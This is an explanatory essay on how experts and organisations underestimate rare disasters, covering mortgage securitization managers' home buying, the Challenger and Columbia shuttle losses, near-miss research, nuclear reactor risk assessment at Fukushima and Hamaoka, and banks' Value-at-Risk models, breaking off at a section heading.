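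The researchers took 400 names from the register of the 2006 conference of the American Securitization Forum, the trade group for firms that bundle loans into securities and sell them to investors. These were mid-level managers, typically vice presidents and managing directors, who worked on mortgages at firms such as Lehman Brothers, Citigroup and Countrywide. Many were responsible for valuing mortgage securities. The researchers compared them with 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers of similar age and location who did not specialise in property. The analysts worked for similar firms, and their pay also rose in the boom. Public records showed which homes each person bought and sold from 2000 to 2010.

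If the managers had expected a crash, they would probably have sold homes before it. Even if they kept their homes because moving is a nuisance and crashes are hard to time, they would probably at least have avoided buying more property.

| Per 100 homeowners | Securitization managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
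| 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Bought an extra or more expensive home, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers sold no more than the analysts, and in 2005, near the top of the market, they bought considerably more. The difference in buying was larger in Southern California, where the bubble was more extreme, than around New York.

The researchers also checked whether the managers had protected themselves in less visible ways. The managers had borrowed about 80% of the purchase price, much like the others, and showed no special preference for states where defaulting borrowers can more easily walk away from a mortgage. They also didn't buy cautiously for their income. Their average purchase rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times annual income during the boom, similar to the analysts' rise from 2.9 to 3.1.

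By the end of 2010, the managers' property dealings had left them worse off than if they had kept the homes they owned in 2000. After adjusting for age, their shortfall was 2.7 percentage points larger than the analysts'. An earlier draft, *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2012), measured returns from 2004 and found no significant difference between the groups. The claim that the managers did worse than the analysts is therefore less secure than the claim that they did no better, but doing no better is enough to count against the idea that they secretly knew the crash was coming.

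This is good evidence that most of these managers sincerely failed to expect a nationwide fall in house prices. They may still have known that particular loans were bad. Emails from later lawsuits show people in the business deriding the securities they handled as garbage. A trader could believe that and still feel safe buying a second home if he or she expected the damage to stay among the riskiest borrowers. In their summary for VoxEU, the researchers accept the evidence that bad incentives led to careless lending, and argue only that if Wall Street was complicit, it did not expect a wider crash. They could not see every investment, so some managers may have bet against housing elsewhere, though such bets were difficult and costly.

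The study did not include senior executives. According to the 2012 draft, the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers cashed out large sums between 2000 and 2008. But executives who are paid in shares often sell some regardless of what they expect, so these sales don't show what they knew.

The managers' sincerity also doesn't settle whether they should have known better, since perhaps nobody could have foreseen the crash. The 2012 draft compared them with a group of property lawyers, who knew the housing market but had no direct part in the deals. The lawyers bought less aggressively and earned significantly better returns, which suggests that people with less at stake could see the warning signs. This comparison deserves less weight than the other findings because the published article omits it.

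It is harder to establish whether pay shaped the managers' optimism. Compared with keeping what they already had, managers at firms that issued mortgage securities did 6 percentage points worse on their own homes than those who worked for investors buying the securities. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the issuers' managers may have persuaded themselves, since issuers had to convince customers that the securities were sound. But people who already trusted the housing market may have been more likely to take those jobs, and Cheng and colleagues point out on VoxEU that firms may prefer to hire optimists because they cost less to motivate.

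## How a run without disaster lowers the estimate

House prices had been rising for years when the securitization managers bought their extra homes, so experience seemed to support their optimism. A run of good results can lower people's estimate of a risk even when the results contain warnings. The best-documented case is NASA's space shuttle, which flew 24 times without losing a crew. The 25th flight ended on 28 January 1986 when Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

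The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the accident, used the term *normalization of deviance* for the way people gradually accept warning signs as normal because no disaster has followed them. This can happen even if nobody wants a particular answer, though many people at NASA did.

### How damaged seals became acceptable

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments. Two rubber O-rings, one of them a backup, sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. The design did not allow for any erosion of the rings, but engineers found some after the second flight, in 1981.

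Nobody could watch the seals during a flight. As Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains, engineers had to wait for the shuttle to return before they could work out what had gone wrong and try a fix, such as heat-resistant putty. The damage recurred, but the shuttle kept coming back. Engineers and managers decided that some erosion was an acceptable risk, reasoning that the backup ring would hold if the first one failed. They then judged new damage against the damage they had already accepted rather than the original standard, which allowed none. As Meiksins notes in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision* (1997), they still considered the risk acceptable after some backup rings had been damaged too.

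In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, rejected one of the arguments for flying. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to one-third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor, because the beam shouldn't have cracked. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

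Feynman found the same drift in the shuttle's main engines. NASA's original rule was to approve an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had run for twice as long without failing. Inspectors then found cracked turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. A twofold margin would have set the limit below 690 seconds, but NASA set it at 1,375. Officials also argued that only a complete fracture, not a crack, counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

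By contrast, a separate team tested the flight software as a suspicious customer would, and treated every error as serious even though it had harmed nobody. Feynman saw no sign of slipping standards there, which suggests that drift is avoidable even in an organisation under pressure to launch. High standards didn't make the software safe, however. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) reports that it still contained more than 300 undiscovered errors when Challenger was lost.

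### The night before the launch

With very cold weather forecast for the launch, NASA held a teleconference with Thiokol on the evening of 27 January. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous flight. One of them, a seal specialist named Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failed joint could kill a crew. NASA's managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and recommended the launch, which went ahead at 36°F.

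The engineers who opposed launching Challenger had little data, so their case looked weak. The worst leak of gas past an O-ring had happened on the coldest flight, but a warm flight had leaked too. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they would have had to prove it was safe. His colleagues later shunned him for speaking out.

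The presidential commission later compared all the previous flights, including those with no damage, a comparison nobody had made the night before the launch. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with only three of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. The undamaged flights had helped persuade NASA that the seals were safe, but comparing them with the damaged flights gave evidence that cold made the seals dangerous.

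### Conformity or calculated wrongdoing

The commission reported that NASA had known of O-ring damage for years and that its managers had not told their superiors about the engineers' objections. Many people concluded that managers under pressure to keep to the schedule had knowingly risked the crew's lives.

Vaughan started out with the same view. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recalls looking for a case of organisational misconduct and picking the three most controversial rule violations that the commission had alleged. She found that the managers had followed NASA's rules in each case. She then used a collection of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents to reconstruct nearly a decade of decisions about the boosters, and concluded that the accident was the result of "mistake, not misconduct". Feynman had compared relying on past flights to Russian roulette, where surviving the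 first shot is little comfort for the next. In a passage that Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reproduces, Vaughan replies that nobody was playing Russian roulette, because engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced both engineers and managers that it was safe to fly.

Meiksins finds most of this persuasive but objects that people can follow every rule while knowing they are taking an unjustifiable risk, so compliance doesn't prove good faith. Vaughan also had less access to events at Thiokol than at NASA. Contractors very rarely advised against a launch, yet Thiokol's engineers did so without firm data. Meiksins infers that they may have been more worried beforehand than the records show, and Boisjoly's memo supports this.

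*The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, a NASA paper, puts the blame higher up and earlier. It argues that the agency stopped calculating risks during the Moon programme because the results were alarmingly high and might worry the public, and that the shuttle's designers, working without risk analysis, then chose a dangerous design. If that is right, the managers of 1986 may have been sincere in their confidence partly because their predecessors had chosen not to produce the figures that would have contradicted it.

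Vaughan's account explains the years of drift better than the night before the launch. By then, the engineers who knew the seals best no longer accepted the risk, and managers overruled them. Her explanation of the earlier years implies, as she points out in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, that the threat of punishment does little to deter people who don't think they are doing anything wrong.

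### One in 100,000, one in 100 or one in ten

Feynman found that NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If management were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Engineers also disagreed with each other. NASA's own engineers estimated the chance of a failure of the main engines alone at 1 in 300, while engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated it at 1 in 10,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

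NASA could have estimated the shuttle's risk from the record of other rockets. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a mature design with carefully chosen parts might get below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials answered that those rockets carried no crew, and that for the shuttle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He suspected managers had either exaggerated to protect NASA's funding or believed the figure because they were so out of touch with their engineers.

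In 2011, NASA published an analysis that used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risks of earlier shuttle flights. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, relays an advance report from the newspaper Florida Today. The report put the risk of a catastrophic accident at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's final flight.

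If the risk per flight is p, the chance of 24 successes in a row is (1 − p)^24, which falls to 5% when p is 11.7%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the shuttle's 24 successes ruled out only risks above about 12%, or 1 in 8.5. They did not prove safety, and neither did the few calm years from which bankers estimated their extreme losses.

| Estimated risk per flight | Source | Chance of 24 successes |
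|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA management | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | Working engineers | 79% |
| 1 in 9, then 1 in 10 | Retrospective analysis | 7% |

The 7% is a reason to ask whether hindsight made the retrospective figures too high. Analysts who know that a seal failed may overestimate the chance of failure. The published study also gives a risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight, slightly lower than the newspaper's figure. If each of the first nine flights had that risk, the chance of 24 successes would be 9%.

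But stopping the count just before the accident makes the retrospective figures look less plausible than they are. Over all 25 flights, they imply 2.6 losses on average, with about a 25% chance of one loss or none. So the true risk may well have been lower than 1 in 10, but the flight record doesn't contradict that figure. New rockets also fail often. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett examined 19 launch systems and found that about 28% of the first few launches failed to reach orbit, compared with 7% of launches in the long run. Most of those rockets carried no crew, however.

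Benjamin and colleagues excluded what NASA had learned from its two shuttle accidents and found that a detailed study just before Challenger would have put the risk at roughly 1 in 50. That is about a fifth of the retrospective risk, but 2,000 times management's figure. John Shannon, the shuttle programme's manager in 2011, was therefore only partly right when he told Florida Today that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. Benjamin and colleagues also cite a consultant who used failure data in 1983 to estimate a risk of about 1 in 35. A year earlier, another firm had relied on engineering judgment and estimated between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

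Successful flights didn't make the shuttle much safer. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The risk fell substantially only after accidents revealed those causes.

### Why near misses reassure people

A *near miss* is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, partly by luck. It should often raise the estimated risk. Suppose, for example, that engineers think there is a 10% chance that a seal design is faulty. A sound seal erodes harmlessly on 1% of flights and destroys the vehicle on 0.01%. A faulty seal erodes harmlessly on 30% and destroys the vehicle on 1%. The risk of losing the vehicle is then about 1 in 917 per flight.

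If a seal erodes, the flight is strong evidence of danger even though the vehicle survives. The chance that the design is faulty rises to 77%, and the estimated risk on the next flight rises to about 1 in 130. An engineer who ignores the erosion and records only a success would instead treat the flight as very weak evidence of safety and lower the estimated risk to 1 in 925.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people tend to count a near miss as a success. They asked students, along with NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager much like the successful one, even though only luck separated the near miss from failure.

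In a second set of experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide how much to risk damaging its wheels. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer but did not necessarily think failure had become less likely. An organisation could therefore leave its published risk estimate unchanged while its staff took bigger chances.

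Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much from this effect. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes research by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin on floods and hurricanes. In the research, both professional risk experts and the public took fewer precautions after a near miss.

The effect depends on how people see the event. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimated later danger when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but were more careful when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Managers can influence which view people take. According to the trade publication Design World, a study of anomalies in uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010 found that the agency recognised near misses better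 when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project.

### Columbia and the Washington collision

NASA repeated its mistake with a different part of the shuttle. Pieces of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle on many flights, and *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* describes how NASA came to regard these strikes as normal. In 1988, a shuttle lost a heat-shield tile and the metal underneath partly melted. According to Big Think, the crew survived because a steel plate happened to cover the aluminium at that spot. In 2003, foam hit Columbia's left wing during launch, and the shuttle broke apart on its return, killing all seven crew members.

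NASA's official estimates became more optimistic as successful flights accumulated. The New York Times (2005) reports that the agency put the risk at 1 in 50 when flights resumed in 1988, then at 1 in 145, 1 in 161 and finally, in 1998, 1 in 254. Some of this fall was justified, since the redesign after Challenger had cut the risk by about 40%, according to Benjamin and colleagues. But in 1998, the year of its lowest estimate, NASA also stopped using Freon to apply the foam, to comply with a federal directive. More debris began to hit the shuttle, which raised the total risk by about 80%.

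Near misses also preceded the collision of an army helicopter and a passenger jet near Washington's Reagan National Airport on 29 January 2025, which killed 67 people. In March 2025, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that helicopters and airliners there had passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 13 times a day. In 85 cases they had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

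The Federal Aviation Administration, which runs air traffic control, had access to these records but did not close the helicopter route until after the collision. The 85 closest encounters occurred during a period with 944,179 airline takeoffs and landings, so a controller could have worked there for years and seen every encounter end safely. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* observes that near misses look like false alarms to most people until something bad happens. Some are false alarms, and nobody can tell how dangerous the 85 encounters were without figures from airports that had similar encounters but no collision.

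## How reactor accident probabilities are calculated and what they leave out

NASA made little use of risk calculations before it lost Challenger, but the nuclear industry has relied on them since the 1970s. Its engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment*, which calculates the probability of an accident from the failure rates of parts and the ways their failures combine. The main result is the *core damage frequency*, the expected number of severe fuel-damage accidents per reactor per year. Other engineers can check the arithmetic, so a manager can't just announce a reassuring figure. But someone still has to choose which accidents to include and estimate how often a huge earthquake or flood will strike, and that person often works for the plant's owner.

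### Multiplying failures

Reactor fuel stays hot after shutdown, so pumps must keep water moving over it. Suppose a plant's pumps run on outside power, with two diesel generators in reserve. A fault tree starts from the accident and traces it back to its causes:

- The core suffers damage if either
  - all four of these happen:
    - outside power fails (1 in 20 per year)
    - generator A fails (1 in 20)
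    - generator B fails (1 in 20)
    - nobody restores power before the fuel overheats (1 in 10)
  - or a flood knocks out the outside power and every generator for days

Engineers multiply the probabilities of independent failures that must coincide. Where any one cause is enough, they add them, which is accurate as long as the probabilities are small. Without the flood, the yearly risk is 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/10, or 1 in 80,000, and a third generator would make it 20 times smaller. With the flood, the result depends mostly on how often the analyst thinks the water will come:

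| Assumed frequency of the flood | Risk per year, two generators | Risk per year, three generators |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Once in 100,000 years | 1 in 44,000 | 1 in 94,000 |
| Once in 1,000 years | 1 in 990 | 1 in 1,000 |

Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, cites a 1966 General Electric estimate that ignored the possibility of one event disabling several safety systems. The company gave each of three systems a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a year and multiplied the three probabilities to get one in a million. In 2011, a tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at Fukushima Daiichi at once. If each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing, independently of the rest, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be about 1 in 100 billion.

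Analysts have known about this problem for decades, and today's models are far more careful. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), one of whom works at the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland, report in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* that the plant's assessment contains 4,260 fault trees and 350 groups of parts that might fail together. But analysts can't use fault trees to work out how often a 15-metre wave will arrive, however many they build.

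Analysts also cannot prove that their list of accidents is complete. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the US regulator's models had missed 30% of the significant near misses at American reactors between 2000 and 2010. Most analysts paid little attention to shut-down reactors until a French study in 1990 found that these could, under some conditions, be about as risky as reactors at full power. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission report, adds that published ranges of uncertainty typically leave out sabotage and ageing. Some errors, however, have made reactors look more dangerous. Early analysts had to guess how often the events that start an accident would occur, and later data showed that they had guessed too high.

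### Two American studies

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published WASH-740, its first study of a major reactor accident. The study estimated that the worst case would kill 3,400 people but did not calculate how likely that was. In 1964 the commission asked Brookhaven National Laboratory for an update. Reactors had grown much larger by then, and the update's worst case was about 45,000 deaths.

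The commission did not publish the update. In 1965 it told Congress that the consequences could be worse than the 1957 study had estimated, but gave no figures. It released the working papers only in 1973, after critics threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials reasonably worried that the public would mistake an extremely unlikely worst case for a forecast. But whatever they believed about the odds, it was selective reporting to let the 1957 estimate of 3,400 deaths stand for eight years while withholding a much higher one.

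The next study, WASH-1400, did calculate the odds. A team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, began it for the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation when Congress split up the old agency, published it in 1975. WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for a country with 100 reactors. Its executive summary compared the danger to the public with that from meteorites.

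The regulator then asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the panel endorsed the method but found that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The panel couldn't tell whether the calculated odds were too high or too low, and it thought the summary described the report badly. In January 1979 the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the summary. According to Raju, the regulator also said it did not consider the study's figures for overall accident risk reliable. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island happened about ten weeks later.

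Three Mile Island didn't refute WASH-1400, which had shown that small leaks and human error could matter more than the giant pipe break regulators had planned for. The accident began with a stuck valve and operators who misread it. Siu and colleagues count about 3,840 reactor-years of American operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), with that single core damage accident. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one accident in that time would be 17%. But WASH-1400 reached its figure without quantifying the risk from earthquakes, fires or floods, so the total should have been higher even if everything else was right.

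### Predictions against the world's record

The world's reactors had run for roughly 14,400 reactor-years by the time of Fukushima, with major accidents at three sites: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima. If λ is the number of accidents that a calculated frequency predicts, and accidents at different sites are independent, the chance of three or more is

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2).

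Raju cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's total of 15,247 reactor-years at the end of 2012. A little over 400 reactors have been operating since then, which brings the total to about 21,000. No power reactor is known to have melted down since Fukushima.

| Core damage frequency | Accidents predicted by 2011 | Chance of three or more | Accidents predicted by 2026 | Chance of three or more |
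|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 | 18% | 2.1 | 35% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.14 | 0.04% | 0.21 | 0.13% |

The industry's whole history fits an average of 1 in 10,000 well enough, but 1 in 100,000 is very hard to believe. The figures for 2011 are somewhat unfair to the industry because people calculated them in response to an accident, and a count that stops just after a disaster tends to exaggerate the rate.

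Some authors count many more than three. The physicist Thomas Cochran's 2011 list has 11 core melts, counting each of the three wrecked Fukushima reactors separately. It also includes early experimental and demonstration plants, such as the Sodium Reactor Experiment in California, and smaller accidents in which only part of the fuel melted. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) counts four, adding a British accident in 1967 to those at the three famous sites.

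| Count | What it includes | Accidents | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran | Any reactor ever connected to the grid | 11 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Raju | Significant melting in commercial reactors | 8 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | Major accidents at commercial plants | 5 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Rose and Sweeting | Core melts in power reactors, Fukushima counted once | 4 | 1 in 3,700 |

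Fukushima should count three times in an estimate of how often a reactor melts, since all three reactors contributed reactor-years to the total, but only once in a test that assumes independent accidents, because a single wave caused all three meltdowns. Including the experimental plants is harder to justify. O'Reilly's *General Conclusions* compares the count of 11 with modern calculations and finds a gap of 10 to 100 times, but those calculations describe commercial reactors, not prototypes from the 1950s. Even with the lowest count, the estimate is uncertain, and Rose and Sweeting's 95% confidence interval runs from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548 reactor-years.

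### Whether old accidents can test new reactors

Raju asked how likely it is that the manufacturers' figures are right, given the accidents that have happened. The French company Areva calculated a core damage frequency of about 1 in 1.4 million for its EPR reactor. Raju began by treating every possible accident rate as equally plausible and then updated on the record. After n accidents in T reactor-years, the probability that the true rate is no higher than a very small claimed rate r is approximately

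(r × T)^(n+1) / (n+1)!

For the EPR, r × T is 0.0108. With eight accidents, the probability that Areva's figure is right comes to about 5 × 10⁻²⁴. Counting Fukushima as one accident raises it to 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is still effectively zero. Raju takes this as overwhelming evidence that the method is seriously flawed. He suspects that the industry privately agrees, because it insists on limits to its liability.

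The regulator replies that the calculation treats all reactors as interchangeable. Siu and colleagues prepared their report after a commissioner, George Apostolakis, asked for an answer to critics who had used global accident statistics. They argue that a Soviet reactor from the 1980s is weak evidence about an American plant today, and that owners have made many improvements since Three Mile Island. Recent assessments of 61 American reactors put each one's chance of core damage between about 1 in 250,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year, with a typical value of 1 in 20,000. Together these imply about a 5% chance of a core damage accident somewhere in the United States in ten years.

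Raju anticipated the point about improvement and ran a second test in which reactors became safer with experience. The probability for the EPR rose to 10⁻¹¹ at most. But this version assumed that safety had improved no more than 50-fold since the first commercial reactors, while Areva's figure is more than 700 times better than Raju's own historical average. The limit of 50 almost rules out Areva's claim before the data come in. (Raju also dates Three Mile Island and Chernobyl two years too early in this test, which makes little difference.)

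The regulator is right that the pooled record can't refute a figure for one modern plant, but the same argument leaves manufacturers without an accident record to support their figures. To show with 95% confidence that a reactor's annual risk is below 1 in 1.4 million, 400 identical reactors would have to run for more than 10,000 years without an accident. Siu and colleagues concede that a large gap between calculations and global statistics should prompt analysts to re-examine their models.

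Researchers can use near misses to measure improvement without waiting for meltdowns. Wheatley and colleagues gave each American near miss a conditional probability of core damage and added these up, so an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage counts as a thousandth of an accident. By this measure, the American rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to below 1 in 10,000. This is encouraging, but the conditional probabilities come from the same kind of model that is in dispute, and the researchers warn that they may not fully capture rare disasters beyond what a plant was designed for. Rose and Sweeting instead counted known incidents and accidents worldwide and found that the rate fell only from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010.

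### The 15.7-metre estimate at Fukushima

In 2002, Japan's government published a long-term earthquake assessment that implied a large tsunami could strike the coast at Fukushima. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in 2008 a unit of the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), used the assessment to estimate a wave of up to 15.7 metres. The reactors stood about 10 metres above sea level, and the company's official estimate of the highest wave was about 6 metres.

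TEPCO's executives asked an engineering society to study the question further instead of ordering new defences. *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, a critical account from the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, reports that they delayed and rejected measures employees had requested. The company gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

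A tougher regulator might have asked for it sooner. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In 2012 an inquiry appointed by Japan's parliament called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It called this *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests or share the outlook of the industry it oversees. The inquiry also found that the agency and the company had both known since 2006 that a tsunami above ground level could cut all power to the plant, which is the flood branch of the fault tree in the example above.

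Japanese courts have disagreed about what the executives should have done:

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Supreme Court | The state is not liable to evacuees |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Four former executives must pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen |
| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Two former executives are finally acquitted of criminal negligence |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | The executives owe TEPCO nothing |

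The district court held that the 2002 assessment was scientifically reliable and that the executives therefore had a duty to act on it. The high court held that TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that the assessment wasn't a strong enough basis for urgent construction. The court found it understandable that the executives felt no urgency, Newsday (2025) reports. The shareholders who sued said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, and no decision on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026. Maeda (2025), an emeritus law professor, considers the acquittals predictable given earlier Japanese negligence cases.

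In a separate case in September 2026, an Osaka court ordered TEPCO to pay some evacuees about 90 million yen in total but again cleared the state, as Zhang (2026) reports for Xinhua. The court reasoned that stricter regulation would probably not have prevented the accident. The 2011 earthquake was much larger than the one assumed in the 2008 estimate, so a sea wall built to that estimate might have failed. Watertight doors around the generators and switchgear would have been cheaper and would have depended less on predicting the wave's size exactly.

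The acquittals don't settle whether TEPCO understated the risk. A criminal conviction requires proof that the executives could foresee the disaster and had a duty to prevent it, but a company can understate a risk even if neither is true. TEPCO had some reason to doubt the 15.7-metre estimate, but it kept using a figure less than half as high and withheld the higher one from the regulator for nearly three years.

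### Choosing the earthquake at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric wanted to restart two reactors, idle since 2011, at its Hamaoka plant about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo. To do so, it had to estimate the strongest shaking the site could experience. A lower estimate could save money on reinforcement and shorten the work (Adnkronos, *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up*, 2026).

Chubu told the regulator that it simulated 20 random earthquake waves and used the one closest to their average. *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* (Kamisawa, 2026) reports that from about 2012 Chubu's staff instead generated sets of 20 waves repeatedly until one set gave a result they liked. After the regulator asked in 2018 for a more severe assumption about a nearby fault, the staff began choosing the wave they wanted first and then finding 19 others to make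 it look average.

Choosing only the weakest simulated waves can understate the hazard even if none of the waves are invented. Suppose the waves' strength follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15% of the mean. The average of 20 random waves will usually fall within 7% of the true mean, but the weakest 20 out of 1,000 will average 36% below it. Chubu's contractor selected from more than 1,000 waves, and sometimes from nearly 30,000, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

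Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that an outside panel of lawyers confirmed the misconduct in September 2026, finding improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 suspect assessments. According to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear* (2026), top managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team over delays, which may have pushed staff into wrongdoing. The panel did not link the president or the chairman directly to the manipulation, but both resigned. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that senior management had dismissed whistleblowers' warnings in 2019 and 2021.

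After the deception came out, Chubu withdrew its restart applications and planned to record a special loss of 380 billion yen, according to *Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026). It submitted an improvement plan in late November, as *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports, and intends to apply again after reforms.

Japan had replaced its captured regulator in 2012 with a more independent one, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). In 2023 the NRA broadly approved Chubu's earthquake figure. It learned of the fraud only from an outside tip in February 2025. After it began asking questions that May, the company retroactively collected and rewrote data affecting 69 of the 225 assessments. Even a regulator that isn't captured can miss a rigged average if it accepts the 20 waves it receives without asking how many others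 the company threw away.

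## How banks' models gave low estimates of extreme losses

A bank can get a low estimate of its losses by choosing which years of data to include, much as Chubu's staff got a low earthquake figure by choosing which simulated waves to count. Researchers can study banks more closely than reactors because a bank's model predicts losses for every trading day, and a few months of results can show whether those predictions were too low.

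### One portfolio with two estimates

*Value-at-Risk*, or VaR, is a bank's model-based estimate of the daily loss it will exceed on only a small stated share of days, such as 1%. The simplest way to calculate it is to work out what the bank's current portfolio would have lost on each day of some past period, then find the loss it would have exceeded on only 1% of those days.

Suppose a bank holds $1 billion of shares. It could estimate its extreme losses from the last 1,000 trading days, which were calm, or from a longer sample of 4,000 calm days and 1,000 days of turmoil.

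| | Calm sample | Long sample |
|---|---|---|
| Days in the sample | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Days with a loss above $20 million | 10 | 190 |
| Days with a loss above $50 million | 0 | 50 |
| VaR (the loss that 1% of days exceeded) | $20 million | $50 million |

Both figures summarize their samples correctly. But if the turmoil returned, the bank would lose more than $20 million on 15% of days, rather than the 1% implied by the lower figure. It would lose more than $50 million on 5% of days, so even the higher figure would be too low. Neither figure shows whether the bank might lose $51 million or $500 million on its worst days.

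### Why a low figure saved money

Regulators require banks to fund themselves partly with capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Since the late 1990s, large banks have been able to use their own VaR models to work out how much capital they need for their trading. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, describe the basic rule, which is roughly

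capital = k × √10 × one-day VaR,

where k is normally 3 and √10 converts a one-day loss into a ten-day loss. The bank in the example would need $190 million of capital if it reported a VaR of $20 million, but $474 million if it reported $50 million.

Regulators check the model by counting breaches, the days on which the bank loses more than its VaR. A bank with more than four breaches in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher k, which reaches 4 at ten breaches. Even with k at 4, the bank that reported a VaR of $20 million would need only $253 million in capital, little more than half of what the higher VaR would have required at the start. In extreme cases, the regulator can also suspend the model and impose a harsher formula. Even so, the bank benefits from a low VaR immediately, and any penalty comes later, perhaps when the bank can raise capital more cheaply.

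### The calm decade behind the models

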